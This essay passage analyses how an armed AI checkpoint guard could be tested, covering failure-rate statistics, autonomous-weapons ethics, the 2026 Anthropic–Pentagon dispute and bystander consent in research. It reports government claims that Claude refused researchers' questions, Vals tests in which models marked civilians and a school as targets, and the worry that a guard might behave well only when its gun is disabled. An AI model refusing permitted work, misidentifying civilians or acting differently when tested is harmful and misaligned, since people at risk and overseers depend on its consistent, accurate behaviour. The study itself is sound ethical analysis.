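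Commanders will want to skip steps. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous system that a force badly wants for a coming operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already done things that nobody intended, but sending it immediately could save lives. The mission might face the same choice if a bomb went off in the next town while the guard was still in shadow mode. A commander would still have to make that choice even with written conditions, but anyone who wanted to load the gun early would have to sign a statement of which step they were skipping.

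## What could an armed trial among people prove, and would it be enough?

An armed trial on the market road could prove less than its realism suggests, because any guard worth testing would rarely shoot the wrong person. A guard that shot at one innocent driver in ten would probably do so on the first day. But one that made this mistake once in 10,000 ambiguous encounters would have about an even chance of working for a year without an incident, and the trial could not then distinguish it from a guard that never made the mistake.

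### How many clean encounters are enough?

Let p be the chance that the guard wrongly shoots someone in an ambiguous encounter. Suppose that p never changes and that no encounter affects another. The chance of getting through one encounter without a wrongful shooting is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p need a trial so long that a guard with rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

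(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p. So:

n ≈ 3/p

Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, the mission needs about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful shooting to show with 95% confidence that the guard makes fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. At 20 encounters a day, that takes a little over four years.

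The 95 percent figure means that a guard exactly as bad as the limit would pass one trial in 20. It is not the probability that a passing guard is good enough, which also depends on how many of the designs entering trials are bad.

A three-month armed trial would cover only 1,800 encounters. That is enough to rule out rates above roughly one in 600, but guards of very different quality could still pass.

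| True rate of wrongful shootings | Average wait for the first one | Chance of a clean three-month trial | Chance of a clean trial of 30,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 days | 17% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 years | 84% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 years | 98% | 74% |

In the longer trial in the last row, a guard ten times better than the standard would still have about one chance in four of shooting an innocent person. The mission could continue after one wrongful shooting, but it would then need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same conclusion. Reviewers would therefore have a strong incentive to find the shooting justified, because that would shorten the trial by more than two years.

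A guard that wrongly shot someone in one of every 10,000 encounters would do so about every 16 months, and 200 such guards would do so about 146 times a year. To show that all 200 together would cause fewer than one wrongful shooting a year, the mission would need about 4.4 million encounters without one. One checkpoint would take 600 years to reach that number. The whole force would take three years, but it would have to be in full service to do so.

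A trial on a quiet road provides even less evidence about whether the guard wrongly holds fire. By the same formula, showing that it stops at least 95 percent of attackers would require it to stop 59 attacks in a row. At one attack a year, that would take 59 years, so testers would have to stage the attacks with the gun disabled.

### Learning of a failure by shooting someone

Suppose the guard's true error rate is one in 1,000. On average, the mission finds this out after 50 days, when the guard fires on an innocent driver. If the gun were disabled, the log would contain the same order to fire at the same minibus, but the driver would be unharmed.

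The arithmetic is the same whether the gun is armed or disabled, because the formula uses the number of decisions rather than the number of shots. The two records differ only if disabling the gun changes how the guard decides or how people on the road behave, and it may change both.

If it changes neither very much, the disabled gun gives better evidence about a bad guard. The mission would have to stop an armed trial at the first wrongful shooting, which would leave engineers with one case to study and a very rough estimate of the rate. With a disabled gun, they could run the trial for 30,000 encounters and collect about 30 wrongful orders to fire, perhaps enough to notice that most involved motorcycles or a low sun. They could also record at 50 checkpoints at once and finish in a month. Fifty armed guards would be just as quick, but at this failure rate they would wrongly shoot about one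 person a day.

An armed trial could add evidence of failures that appear only when the gun is loaded. If a long trial with a disabled gun had already shown a failure rate below one in 10,000, three months with a loaded gun would be likely to reveal a difference only if loading it raised the rate to about one in 600, at least a sixteenfold increase. A brief armed trial could therefore detect a very large increase in the guard's failure rate, but it would probably miss a threefold increase.

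### Why a real road needs more than the formula

The formula assumes that the future will resemble the trial, but people on the road have reasons to make it differ. A bomber can watch the guard for months to find a disguise that works, so a clean record up to that point is poor evidence of how the guard will perform afterward. An armed group might also frighten a driver into speeding at the barrier so that the guard shoots an innocent person and the town turns against the mission. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, count deliberate distortion of what a system senses among the distinctive risks of AI weapons, since war always involves adversaries.

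Encounters also resemble one another. If the minibus with bad brakes overshoots the sign every morning, its 300th visit adds little to what testers learned from the first few. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in a group and r measures how alike they are. If each day's 20 encounters form a group and r is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, the divisor is 2.9. The 30,000 encounters then provide as much information as about 10,300 independent ones, and the trial would need to last about 12 years to provide as much as 30,000 independent ones.

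Software updates weaken the trial's evidence the most. A month brings about 600 encounters, so a guard whose software changes monthly never has a record that rules out rates much below one in 200. Davidovic and Regan propose "modular testing", with rules for which tests to repeat after which changes. The mission would then not have to start again after engineers replaced the loudspeaker. Modular testing helps less when the decision software changes, because engineers often cannot tell which decisions the change has affected. Davidovic and Regan also point out that a system that keeps learning in service may in effect become a new weapon, and that a new setting may require new tests even if nobody has altered the system. It may be hard to decide what counts as a new setting, such as whether a four-year record on a dry road still applies in the first month of heavy rain.

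### Waymo's 270 million miles

Driverless taxis show how much experience it takes to support a claim about rare harm. The American robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

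Injury crashes are common enough for that mileage to give a fairly precise estimate, but deaths are much rarer. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Waymo's mileage would be only just enough, even with no deaths.

A mile of driving isn't equivalent to an ambiguous encounter, since most miles are uneventful. But even if 1,000 miles counted as one encounter, Waymo's record would equal 270,000 encounters, and the checkpoint would take 37 years to have that many.

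Waymo also had good records of human crashes to compare itself with, which a peacekeeping mission would probably lack. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot someone in one ambiguous encounter in 5,000, and the guard does so in one in 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 235,000 encounters with soldiers and as many with the guard. Halving wrongful shootings would be a great improvement, but a single checkpoint would not have enough ambiguous encounters within a career to demonstrate it.

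New failures still appeared after this much driving. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Because several cars entered the same closure, the incident suggests that it is unsafe to treat machines with the same software as independent. If 200 guards shared a fault, the first funeral convoy with headlights on might trigger it at several checkpoints on the same day.

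### What would a pass license?

Even if the guard passes a trial that everyone accepts as long enough, whether the mission may then arm it depends partly on who has to prove what. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając divides the burden of proof. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons must show, through rigorous tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of use, that each model can comply with the laws of war. Zając opposes a ban but expects many designs built on machine learning to fail such tests, and thinks that none may pass for some time. The arms industry and interested militaries may then press for easier tests, and Zając regards resisting that pressure as perhaps the most important job for ethicists who work on these weapons.

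Supporters of a ban often make a stronger claim, that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. Zając needs only one counterexample to refute this, and offers uncrewed fighters in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Everyone aboard an enemy aircraft there is a lawful target, and pilots in long-range combat can surrender only by bailing out. The example refutes a claim about every possible weapon, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint guard could comply. The fighter is easy to defend because the closed airspace means it doesn't have to work out who is a civilian, which the guard has to do several times a day.

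*Burden of Proof* thus makes passing a realistic test necessary. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in the same journal, *Ethik und Militär*, explains why a pass could cover only a narrow range of uses. It argues that calling a weapon reliable makes sense only for a specified task, setting and user. Even a rifle's tendency to jam depends on whether it is in a laboratory or a sandy desert, and on whether the soldier keeps the sand out. An autonomous weapon needs a crew to maintain it, correct its software and load it, and their skill affects how well it works.

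The essay also describes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest source of radio waves in view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. In an area with both, such a missile may strike the wrong one while working as designed, and the fault lies with whoever launched it there. Similarly, passing the trial on the market road would support using that guard at that sort of checkpoint with an equally competent crew, but not outside a polling station.

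Because a trial's result depends on context, a guard that failed as a general replacement for soldiers might still pass for a narrower job, such as covering an empty lane at night during a curfew. The essay's argument therefore counts against both blanket approval and blanket rejection.

Davidovic and Regan treat testing as part of a state's duty to prepare for war justly, so that it does not start unjust wars or fight unjustly. In their view, this duty forbids a state from deploying an AI weapon without rigorous testing. They accept that simulation will often be inadequate when the risks are especially high, and say that in many cases testers will need the actual environment. They suggest collecting data there in shadow mode, though an advocate of real stakes might quote their point about needing the actual environment.

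They also recommend gradual fielding, in which a weapon gets permission for riskier tasks step by step, as a junior doctor does. Testing continues for as long as the weapon is in service, and each result justifies at most the next small step. This is statistically sounder than a single examination because later evidence can correct an early mistake. But part of the testing then takes place in service, where failures can harm people.

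Davidovic and Regan add that testers should compare a weapon with the people or simpler machines that could do the same job. For the checkpoint, the alternatives include a soldier and a longer row of sand-filled barrels. An AI guard could do better than the soldier and still be a poor choice if the barrels would save more drivers for less money.

A long clean record may also give commanders the wrong kind of trust. Davidovic and Regan borrow a distinction from Heather Roff and David Danks between trust based on predictability and trust based on values. People trust a rifle because it has worked before, while they trust a colleague in a new situation because they know what the colleague cares about. A trial supports the first kind of trust, but only for the situations that occurred in it. Trusting the system in a situation that never came up, such as the funeral procession, would require something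 closer to the second kind. Roff and Danks argue that the more a weapon learns and adapts, the harder its human teammates will find it to identify its values. A trial without incidents does not solve that problem, whether or not the system is armed.

Competition between states could weaken even a good testing regime. Davidovic and Regan warn that a government fearing a rival's AI weapons may rush its own into service. AI makes this fear worse, because two identical-looking weapons may differ greatly in their software, and neither side can inspect the other's. A four-year trial would be hard to finish if generals believed the enemy was skipping its own.

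### Objections that no failure rate can answer

Some people would object to the armed guard even if it never shot the wrong person. One version of the objection is that a machine violates a person's dignity by killing them, because it can't grasp what a life is worth. This applies to rightly shooting a bomber as much as to wrongly shooting a farmer, so evidence about how often the guard shoots wrongly doesn't address the objection.

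Zając rejects the dignity objection for enemy combatants. An army that attacks them within the laws of war already shows them as much respect as it can while they are trying to kill its soldiers, and more mercy would endanger others. Zając adds that states have a duty to defend their citizens, so anyone who asks a state to give up a useful weapon for reasons outside the laws of war must appeal to values as widely shared as national defence. The reasons should also be ones that people apply to other weapons.

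This reply is less convincing at a checkpoint. Most people on the market road are not combatants, and under the rules for law enforcement even a dangerous driver's life has weight. Someone could extend Zając's reply by arguing that a guard following those stricter rules would already respect the driver. Defenders of the dignity objection would then have to say what was still missing. If they could not, and the guard halved the number of wrongful shootings, the objection would be a weak reason to let the people it would have spared die. But a longer trial could not settle this moral argument.

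Accountability is a stronger objection, partly because it meets Zając's condition. People ask who must answer for the misuse of any weapon. If a soldier shoots a family, investigators can ask what the soldier saw, and a court can punish any crime. If the guard does it, investigators may find that the crew used it correctly and that the shooting fell within the failure rate the mission had accepted. Unlike in the case of the anti-radiation missile, where a negligent user is to blame, there may be nobody who broke the rules.

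Testing can narrow this gap. A trial gives officials an estimated rate of wrongful shootings, and the mission can require one of them to sign a document accepting that rate, which makes it harder for that person to call a later death unforeseeable. An official who signed for 200 guards and a rate of one wrongful shooting in 10,000 encounters would have accepted up to 146 wrongful shootings a year. Governments would have to decide whether that official should then be punished or the mission should pay compensation.

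### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, reliability became part of a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

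Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception mainly as a matter of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability. Better evidence could at least partly remove this objection, but Amodei did not say what failure rate would be low enough.

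The Pentagon's main argument in response is that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). It has not publicly argued that current models are ready. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon also worries about reliability, but its concern is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. The government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

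The two sides therefore mean different things by "reliable". Anthropic worries about a weapon that attacks when it should not, and the Pentagon worries about a model that declines when commanders want it to act. A judgement test would have to measure both failures and would need an agreed list of the orders that a guard ought to refuse. Without that list, Anthropic could count a refusal to fire on a crowd as a success while the Pentagon counted it as a failure.

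In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which shut the company out of defence work. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither decision settled whether current models are good enough to control a weapon.

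On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He objected to terms of service that rule out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

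Tests published in November support Amodei's doubts, though they cover only part of a guard's job. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked models from eight developers to pick out military targets in images. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that many of them regularly chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. They also chose a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike in February had killed more than 100 children. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school as a target in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The tests do not show that any of these models played a part in the strike.

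Anthropic replied that the uses in the tests broke its rules, and repeated that today's systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also said that the tests measured image recognition, not competence in a real operation. This does limit what the tests prove, since a guard that recognises a school perfectly may still misjudge a speeding minibus. But a guard that mistakes a school for a military target has failed before it reaches that harder decision. Vals found this kind of mistake using only images, and a model that makes it in 69 percent of trials has about a 97 percent chance of making it at least once in three.

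## What is owed to bystanders who have not agreed to the risk?

An armed trial on the market road would put a loaded gun in front of people, without asking them, so that a peacekeeping mission could learn whether the gun's controller has good judgement. Opponents object that this wrongs those people even if the guard never fires, because the mission would be risking strangers' lives to get knowledge it wants.

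The objection comes mainly from the ethics of medical research. That field's codes weren't written for armed robots, but their principles don't depend on the kind of danger.

### Principles from medical research

American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. According to Shamoo and Resnik's *Responsible Conduct of Research*, the code stresses informed consent, minimising harm, sound design and social value. It treats a subject's voluntary consent as absolutely essential, and forbids any experiment when there is prior reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the experimenting doctors are also subjects.

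Whether an armed trial breaks the rule on expected deaths depends on how long it lasts. A guard that wrongly shoots someone in one of every 10,000 ambiguous encounters has a 16 percent chance of doing so within three months, so its testers could truthfully say they did not expect it. Showing that a guard errs less often than that takes 30,000 encounters, over which this guard would have a 95 percent chance of wrongly shooting someone. If testers suspect that the guard may be that bad, a trial long enough to find out comes close to one in which they expect it to shoot an innocent person.

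The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It tells researchers to ask whether they need human subjects at all. It recognises that research can also harm subjects' families and society at large, though it normally gives special weight to the subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, argues that this supports a duty to people outside a study.

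The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association last revised in October 2024, still sets no limit on the risk that research may pose to outsiders. Under the declaration, the search for knowledge may never take precedence over the rights and interests of participants. The 2024 revision added that researchers should engage with participants' communities before, during and after a study. When the US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) looked for a duty to outsiders in an earlier version, it relied on a sentence about harm to the environment.

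All three documents mostly protect research subjects, so a driver's rights seem to depend on whether she is one. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop held by the federal office for research ethics, quotes the US rules, which define a subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction. A guard that warns a driver over a loudspeaker and logs her response is interacting with her, so she seems to be a subject, and the mission would need her consent.

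The mission might avoid this by recording only what the guard does. At the workshop, Daniel Nelson, who used to run research oversight at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the example of scientists who fit air monitors to farmers' tractors and collect no data about the farmers. Officially they are studying only the tractor, even though a person is driving it. A mission could likewise claim to be studying only the robot. The woman in the minibus would then lose her right to be asked while facing the same danger, and her protection shouldn't depend on what the mission records.

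### Limits on the risk to people outside a study

Weapons tests have endangered many bystanders. The bioethicist Nir Eyal told the OHRP workshop that nuclear tests had exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation, and that none of them was a research subject or had consented. Even so, most writing on what bystanders are owed comes from medicine.

Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University became interested in bystanders through gene therapy, in which patients can shed modified viruses that reach other people. His *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005) documented similar risks across medicine, biology and the social sciences. At the workshop he proposed a review procedure instead of a maximum risk. Reviewers would ask whether a study endangers bystanders and whether somebody competent is already managing the danger. If nobody is, they would judge the researchers'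 plan for managing it. They could then change the study, prohibit it, or have the researchers ask bystanders for consent as if they were subjects. He defended the procedure on the grounds that the Belmont principles cover bystanders too and that medicine depends on public confidence in research.

In *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research*, Resnik and Sharp (2006) describe an imaginary study of two kits that detect cockroach allergens in people's homes. Only the heads of 50 households enrol, though other people live there too. Resnik and Sharp argue that researchers should protect such people because of the general duty not to cause harm, but they would ignore risks to anyone the research does not directly affect. In 2021 Resnik added that the risk must be reasonable given the value of the research, and that the duty covers only identifiable people or groups. The market town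 is an identifiable group, but a lorry driver passing through from another province may not belong to one, even though he would be exposed to the same gun.

Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, argued that people outside a study need stricter protection than its subjects. Subjects know about the risk, have accepted it and may get something in return, while bystanders may face an unknown risk that they cannot escape and are not paid to bear. Hausman did not propose a numerical limit on the risk. He argued that those at risk should have a say in the rules, which should therefore be made by representative institutions and not by ethics committees.

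The strictest limit came from a panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up vaccine research. Zika can cause severe brain damage in a foetus, and a volunteer might pass it to a sexual partner who knew nothing about the study. The panel, which reported to NIAID, the US institute for infectious diseases, concluded that risks to such people are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero. It reasoned mainly that outsiders generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. It added that risks people have not chosen tend to provoke an especially strong public backlash.

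*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), written by members of the panel, argues more broadly for special review of some research. The review would cover research that poses "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves", if the level of risk is disputed and the benefit to society depends heavily on circumstances. An armed trial on the market road would easily meet these conditions. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* quotes Seema Shah, who chaired the panel, as saying that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders under the existing system.

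Holly Fernandez Lynch, another member of the panel, later questioned the near-zero limit at the OHRP workshop, saying it would give bystanders more protection than some research subjects get. American rules let researchers enrol people without consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life, and she saw no reason to protect bystanders more than that. She suggested that the limit could be even looser if research is not morally different from other activities. Negligence law lets people impose reasonable risks on others without asking, and what counts as reasonable depends on the activity's value and whether a safer way exists. In 2020 she, Shah and others applied a similar standard to proposed infection studies with the Covid-19 virus.

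Invented numbers can illustrate what these limits would mean on the market road. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass the guard each day, 20 of these encounters are ambiguous, and the guard wrongly shoots in one ambiguous encounter in 10,000. The average vehicle then has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly shot at each time it passes. If every such shot killed one person, that would be roughly the risk of death from driving 80 miles on American roads. But a woman whose bad brakes make her overshoot the sign every morning would have 90 ambiguous encounters in three months and about a 1 in 110 chance of being shot at in that time.

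For comparison, NIAID put the risk of dying from the main known complication at about three in a million for the Zika volunteers, who would have been consenting adults under close medical supervision. The woman's chance of being shot is about 3,000 times as high.

| Limit | What it would mean for a three-month armed trial |
|---|---|
| Near zero | The mission must disable the gun or keep the public away |
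| Minimal risk, as in daily life | Perhaps acceptable for a driver who passes once; unacceptable for the woman with bad brakes |
| Reasonable risk, given the value of the knowledge | Unacceptable if a safer trial would teach the same |
| Whatever a representative institution allows | Depends on whether any institution represents the people on the road |

Infection researchers usually protect bystanders by isolating volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping volunteers in a clinic while they are contagious, which reduces the risk to others to near zero. Trials of an armed AI guard can reduce the risk to bystanders to a similar level by using an empty range or removing the weapon's firing pin.

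### An absolute bar

The simplest form of the objection is that nobody may expose people to a risk of death to learn something unless those people have agreed. This would rule out an armed trial among the public, but also much that most people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* notes that driving a car exposes others to risk, and that philosophers have done surprisingly little to work out when this is acceptable.

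Steel (2026) shows in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* why a right to refuse every risk cannot work. Suppose that driving somewhere slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that your floor will collapse on the neighbour below. You have to do one or the other, so if the pedestrian and the neighbour could each forbid you to endanger them, they could leave you with no permitted option.

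A better version of the rule against imposing risk without consent considers whether a trial uses the people it endangers. Walen (2020), in *Using, Risking, and Consent*, argues that researchers normally need consent before exposing their subjects to substantial risk, because they use those subjects as a means of getting results. Researchers do not use bystanders this way, so Walen thinks they can more often endanger bystanders without consent. Hanser (2020), in *Risky research and bystander consent*, warns that there is no quick answer to whether doing so violates bystanders' rights.

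Walen's distinction counts against armed trials, though it may seem to support them. A vaccine study would give the same results if its volunteers never met anyone outside the clinic, but an armed trial on a road with no drivers would give none, because the trial consists of confronting drivers with an armed machine and recording whether it shoots them. The woman in the minibus is therefore part of the experiment, however the mission classifies her, while a stallholder 200 metres away who might be hit by a stray round is a bystander in Walen's sense.

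This supports a narrower rule against using people in a lethal test without their consent. The rule would still permit driving, and it explains why the armed trial seems worse than many activities that kill more people.

Even so, the case for the ban fails when the alternative is also lethal. Soldiers at the checkpoint already point a rifle at the woman every morning. If good evidence suggested that the machine guard would shoot half as many innocent people, a ban meant to protect her would probably leave her in more danger, and she might well prefer the machine. The ban also covers only trials, so a mission could avoid it by skipping the trial and calling the guard's first months ordinary service, which would make the woman no safer. Whether such early use is itself an experiment is a separate question.

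### A threshold for valuable knowledge

A threshold view allows a small risk to bystanders if the knowledge is valuable and nobody can get it more safely. How much the view permits depends on how strictly the second condition is read. The Zika panel considered three readings for NIAID. It thought that requiring the study to be the only way to answer the question was too demanding in an emergency, because nobody knows beforehand which method will work. It thought that requiring the study only to be a rational way to answer the question was too lax. It settled on requiring the study to be the best way, compared with ethically acceptable alternatives.

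This middle reading doesn't justify even a tiny risk from an armed trial if a trial with a disabled gun would reveal the same things. Suppose both trials would reveal that the guard misjudges motorcycles. That discovery might save a hundred lives, but none of them counts in favour of loading the gun, because the discovery could have been made without it. The extra knowledge gained by loading the gun has to outweigh the danger. In most cases there would be very little extra knowledge, since a trial with a disabled gun on the same road would record the same orders to fire.

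An armed trial might be the only way to expose a guard that recognises every disabled gun and behaves well until it has a real one. But the trial would be necessary only for putting that particular guard into service. The mission could instead protect the market by keeping the soldiers, lengthening the row of barrels or buying a simpler machine that cannot tell a disabled gun from a real one. If testers seriously suspect that a guard behaves well only while it is harmless, they have a stronger case that an armed trial is necessary, but also a strong reason not to give the guard a loaded gun near a market.

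The knowledge gained from a trial also has to be useful to somebody. Fernandez Lynch told the OHRP workshop that the Zika panel advised against going ahead partly because vaccine developers did not plan to wait for the results. If a mission has already ordered 200 guards and would deploy them whatever happened in the trial on the market road, it could not justify the trial by what it might learn.

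Even if an armed trial passed these tests, anyone applying the threshold view would still have to decide how much risk is too much. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* concedes that what makes a research risk unacceptable, even when it is proportionate to the benefits, "remains an open question". It also matters whether the mission measures the risk to each person or to the whole town. One chance in a million per vehicle sounds negligible, but over the three months it amounts to a 16 percent chance that somebody in the town gets shot. The mission would need a threshold for each person, so that it could not concentrate the danger on one of them, and another for the whole town, so that it could not expose an unlimited number of people to a small risk each.

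### No more dangerous than a soldier

A comparative view would let the mission run an armed trial if the guard endangers people no more than the soldier it replaces. This avoids the awkward result of the absolute bar, since nobody on the road would be worse off on average. If soldiers wrongly shoot someone in one of every 5,000 ambiguous encounters and the guard does so in one of every 10,000, a three-month trial would cut the expected number of wrongful shootings from 0.36 to 0.18.

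The mission would have to know before the trial began that the guard was safer than the soldiers, and telling their rates apart would take hundreds of thousands of encounters. It could estimate the guard's rate with a disabled gun and the soldiers' rate from their own record. But the more confident it became that the guard was safer, the less it would need an armed trial to find out. It would then be deciding to put the guard into service, and the comparative view is more convincing as a rule for that decision than as a defence of an experiment.

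A lower average risk can also leave some people in more danger. The soldiers know the woman with bad brakes by the second week and wave her through, but the guard may judge her from scratch each morning. Her chance of being shot would then rise from almost nothing to one in 110, even as the town's total risk fell by half. At the OHRP workshop, the philosopher Jonathan Herington asked whether a study may leave some people worse off if others gain. People who cannot afford repairs are probably the most likely to have bad brakes, so the poorest drivers would bear most of the danger. The mission could reduce this unfairness by giving the guard a list of familiar vehicles, but a bomber would then know which minibus to steal.

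Soldiers may also be a bad standard. If soldiers at some checkpoint wrongly shot one ambiguous driver in 500, an AI guard that wrongly shot one in 600 would pass. Residents could reasonably reply that they wanted better-trained soldiers or a longer approach lane. Lowering the risk is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is justified when the mission could easily reduce it further.

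The Zika panel considered a version of this argument. Where mosquitoes already spread the virus, closely monitored volunteers might be no worse off for taking part. The panel told NIAID that the idea was appealing but perhaps impractical, partly because the study might reintroduce the virus or bring in a new strain, adding to the existing danger that was supposed to justify it. The danger at the checkpoint could likewise grow if nervous soldiers with their own rifles stood behind the guard, because either the guard or the soldiers might then shoot a driver.

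### Can anything replace consent?

The mission cannot get consent from everyone who uses the road. There are thousands of them, some are children, and a single refusal would stop the trial. As a substitute for consent, the mission could seek the government's agreement, hold a public meeting, put up a sign or offer payment.

Steel argues that researchers in a legitimate democracy already have the community's permission if they obey its laws, because voters can change those laws. Flawed governments qualify too, since otherwise no real state could approve a road or a tax. But he accepts that a government cannot give permission on behalf of a group with which it is in violent conflict, and peacekeepers often work in places with such conflicts. If the market town supports the rebels, a government minister's signature is little evidence of what the town accepts. UN troops are also normally immune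 from the host country's criminal courts, so the town could not use its own laws to hold them to account.

Steel compares a community without a legitimate government to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors may treat the patient if delay would be harmful and almost anyone would want the treatment. His example from research is a study of cheap roof coatings that keep houses cool, to which few people anywhere would object. But reasonable people disagree strongly about letting a machine decide whether to shoot their neighbours, so researchers cannot assume that a town's residents would agree if asked.

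Consulting the community through public meetings would probably improve the trial, because people in the town know when funerals pass and which drivers are deaf. Fernandez Lynch recommends consultation for finding such dangers and ways to reduce them. But it rarely gives anyone the power to refuse. According to Steel, US rules require consultation before some emergency research without individual consent, and researchers must consider what people tell them but need not follow it. Hausman was sceptical because some communities, he told the OHRP workshop, have no recognised leaders who can negotiate. A trader who sells at the market but lives elsewhere would also have no say in the town's decision.

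Consultation also conflicts with realism. A disabled gun works best as a test if drivers believe it is loaded, so the mission would want to hide the truth from the people it was consulting. Secrecy can create public distrust. In the early 2000s, the authorities in Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled trials of a drug to prevent HIV after public controversies that included rumours that the drug contained the virus. Steel reports that the researchers had consulted people in both countries, but that outsiders could not fully see this consultation. The mission could announce that it was testing a robot guard, that the gun would be disabled for some or all of the trial, and that soldiers were covering the road. This would make the test less realistic, because drivers would be less sure that the gun was loaded, but it would avoid lying to them.

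Warning signs have some value because they give drivers notice. Shah argued at the workshop that unusual risks are worse than familiar ones partly because people don't know how to protect themselves. A driver who reads that a machine is watching can slow down early and keep both hands on the wheel. But reading the sign doesn't amount to agreeing to the risk. If the road is the only way to the market, refusing means losing a day's income. It also means turning round in front of the machine, which may classify that as suspicious.

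The mission could offer a real choice by opening two lanes that take equally long to pass through, one with soldiers and one with the guard. Choosing the guard's lane would come fairly close to consent, at least for adult drivers, though passengers would still depend on the driver's choice. The results would then cover only people who chose that lane, who might be calmer or more curious than the rest.

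A promise to pay victims' families would give them some support and give the people running the trial a financial reason to be careful. It cannot make the trial acceptable to the person who dies. According to SACHRP, the US government began paying reparations in 1975 to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in its Tuskegee study, where researchers had left syphilis untreated. These relatives had probably contracted the disease through the men. The payments acknowledged a wrong to people outside the study, but promising them in advance would not have made the study right. Paying drivers before a trial would be closer to an agreement, though a poor driver might accept a danger that a richer one would refuse.

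Together, these measures could make a trial with a disabled gun fair enough to run, because bystanders would only be filmed, misled about the gun, and delayed or perhaps bumped by a barrier. The measures are much too weak to justify exposing bystanders to the risk of being shot.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Companies already test dangerous machines among people who have not consented. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee supposed to be watching the road had been looking at a phone.

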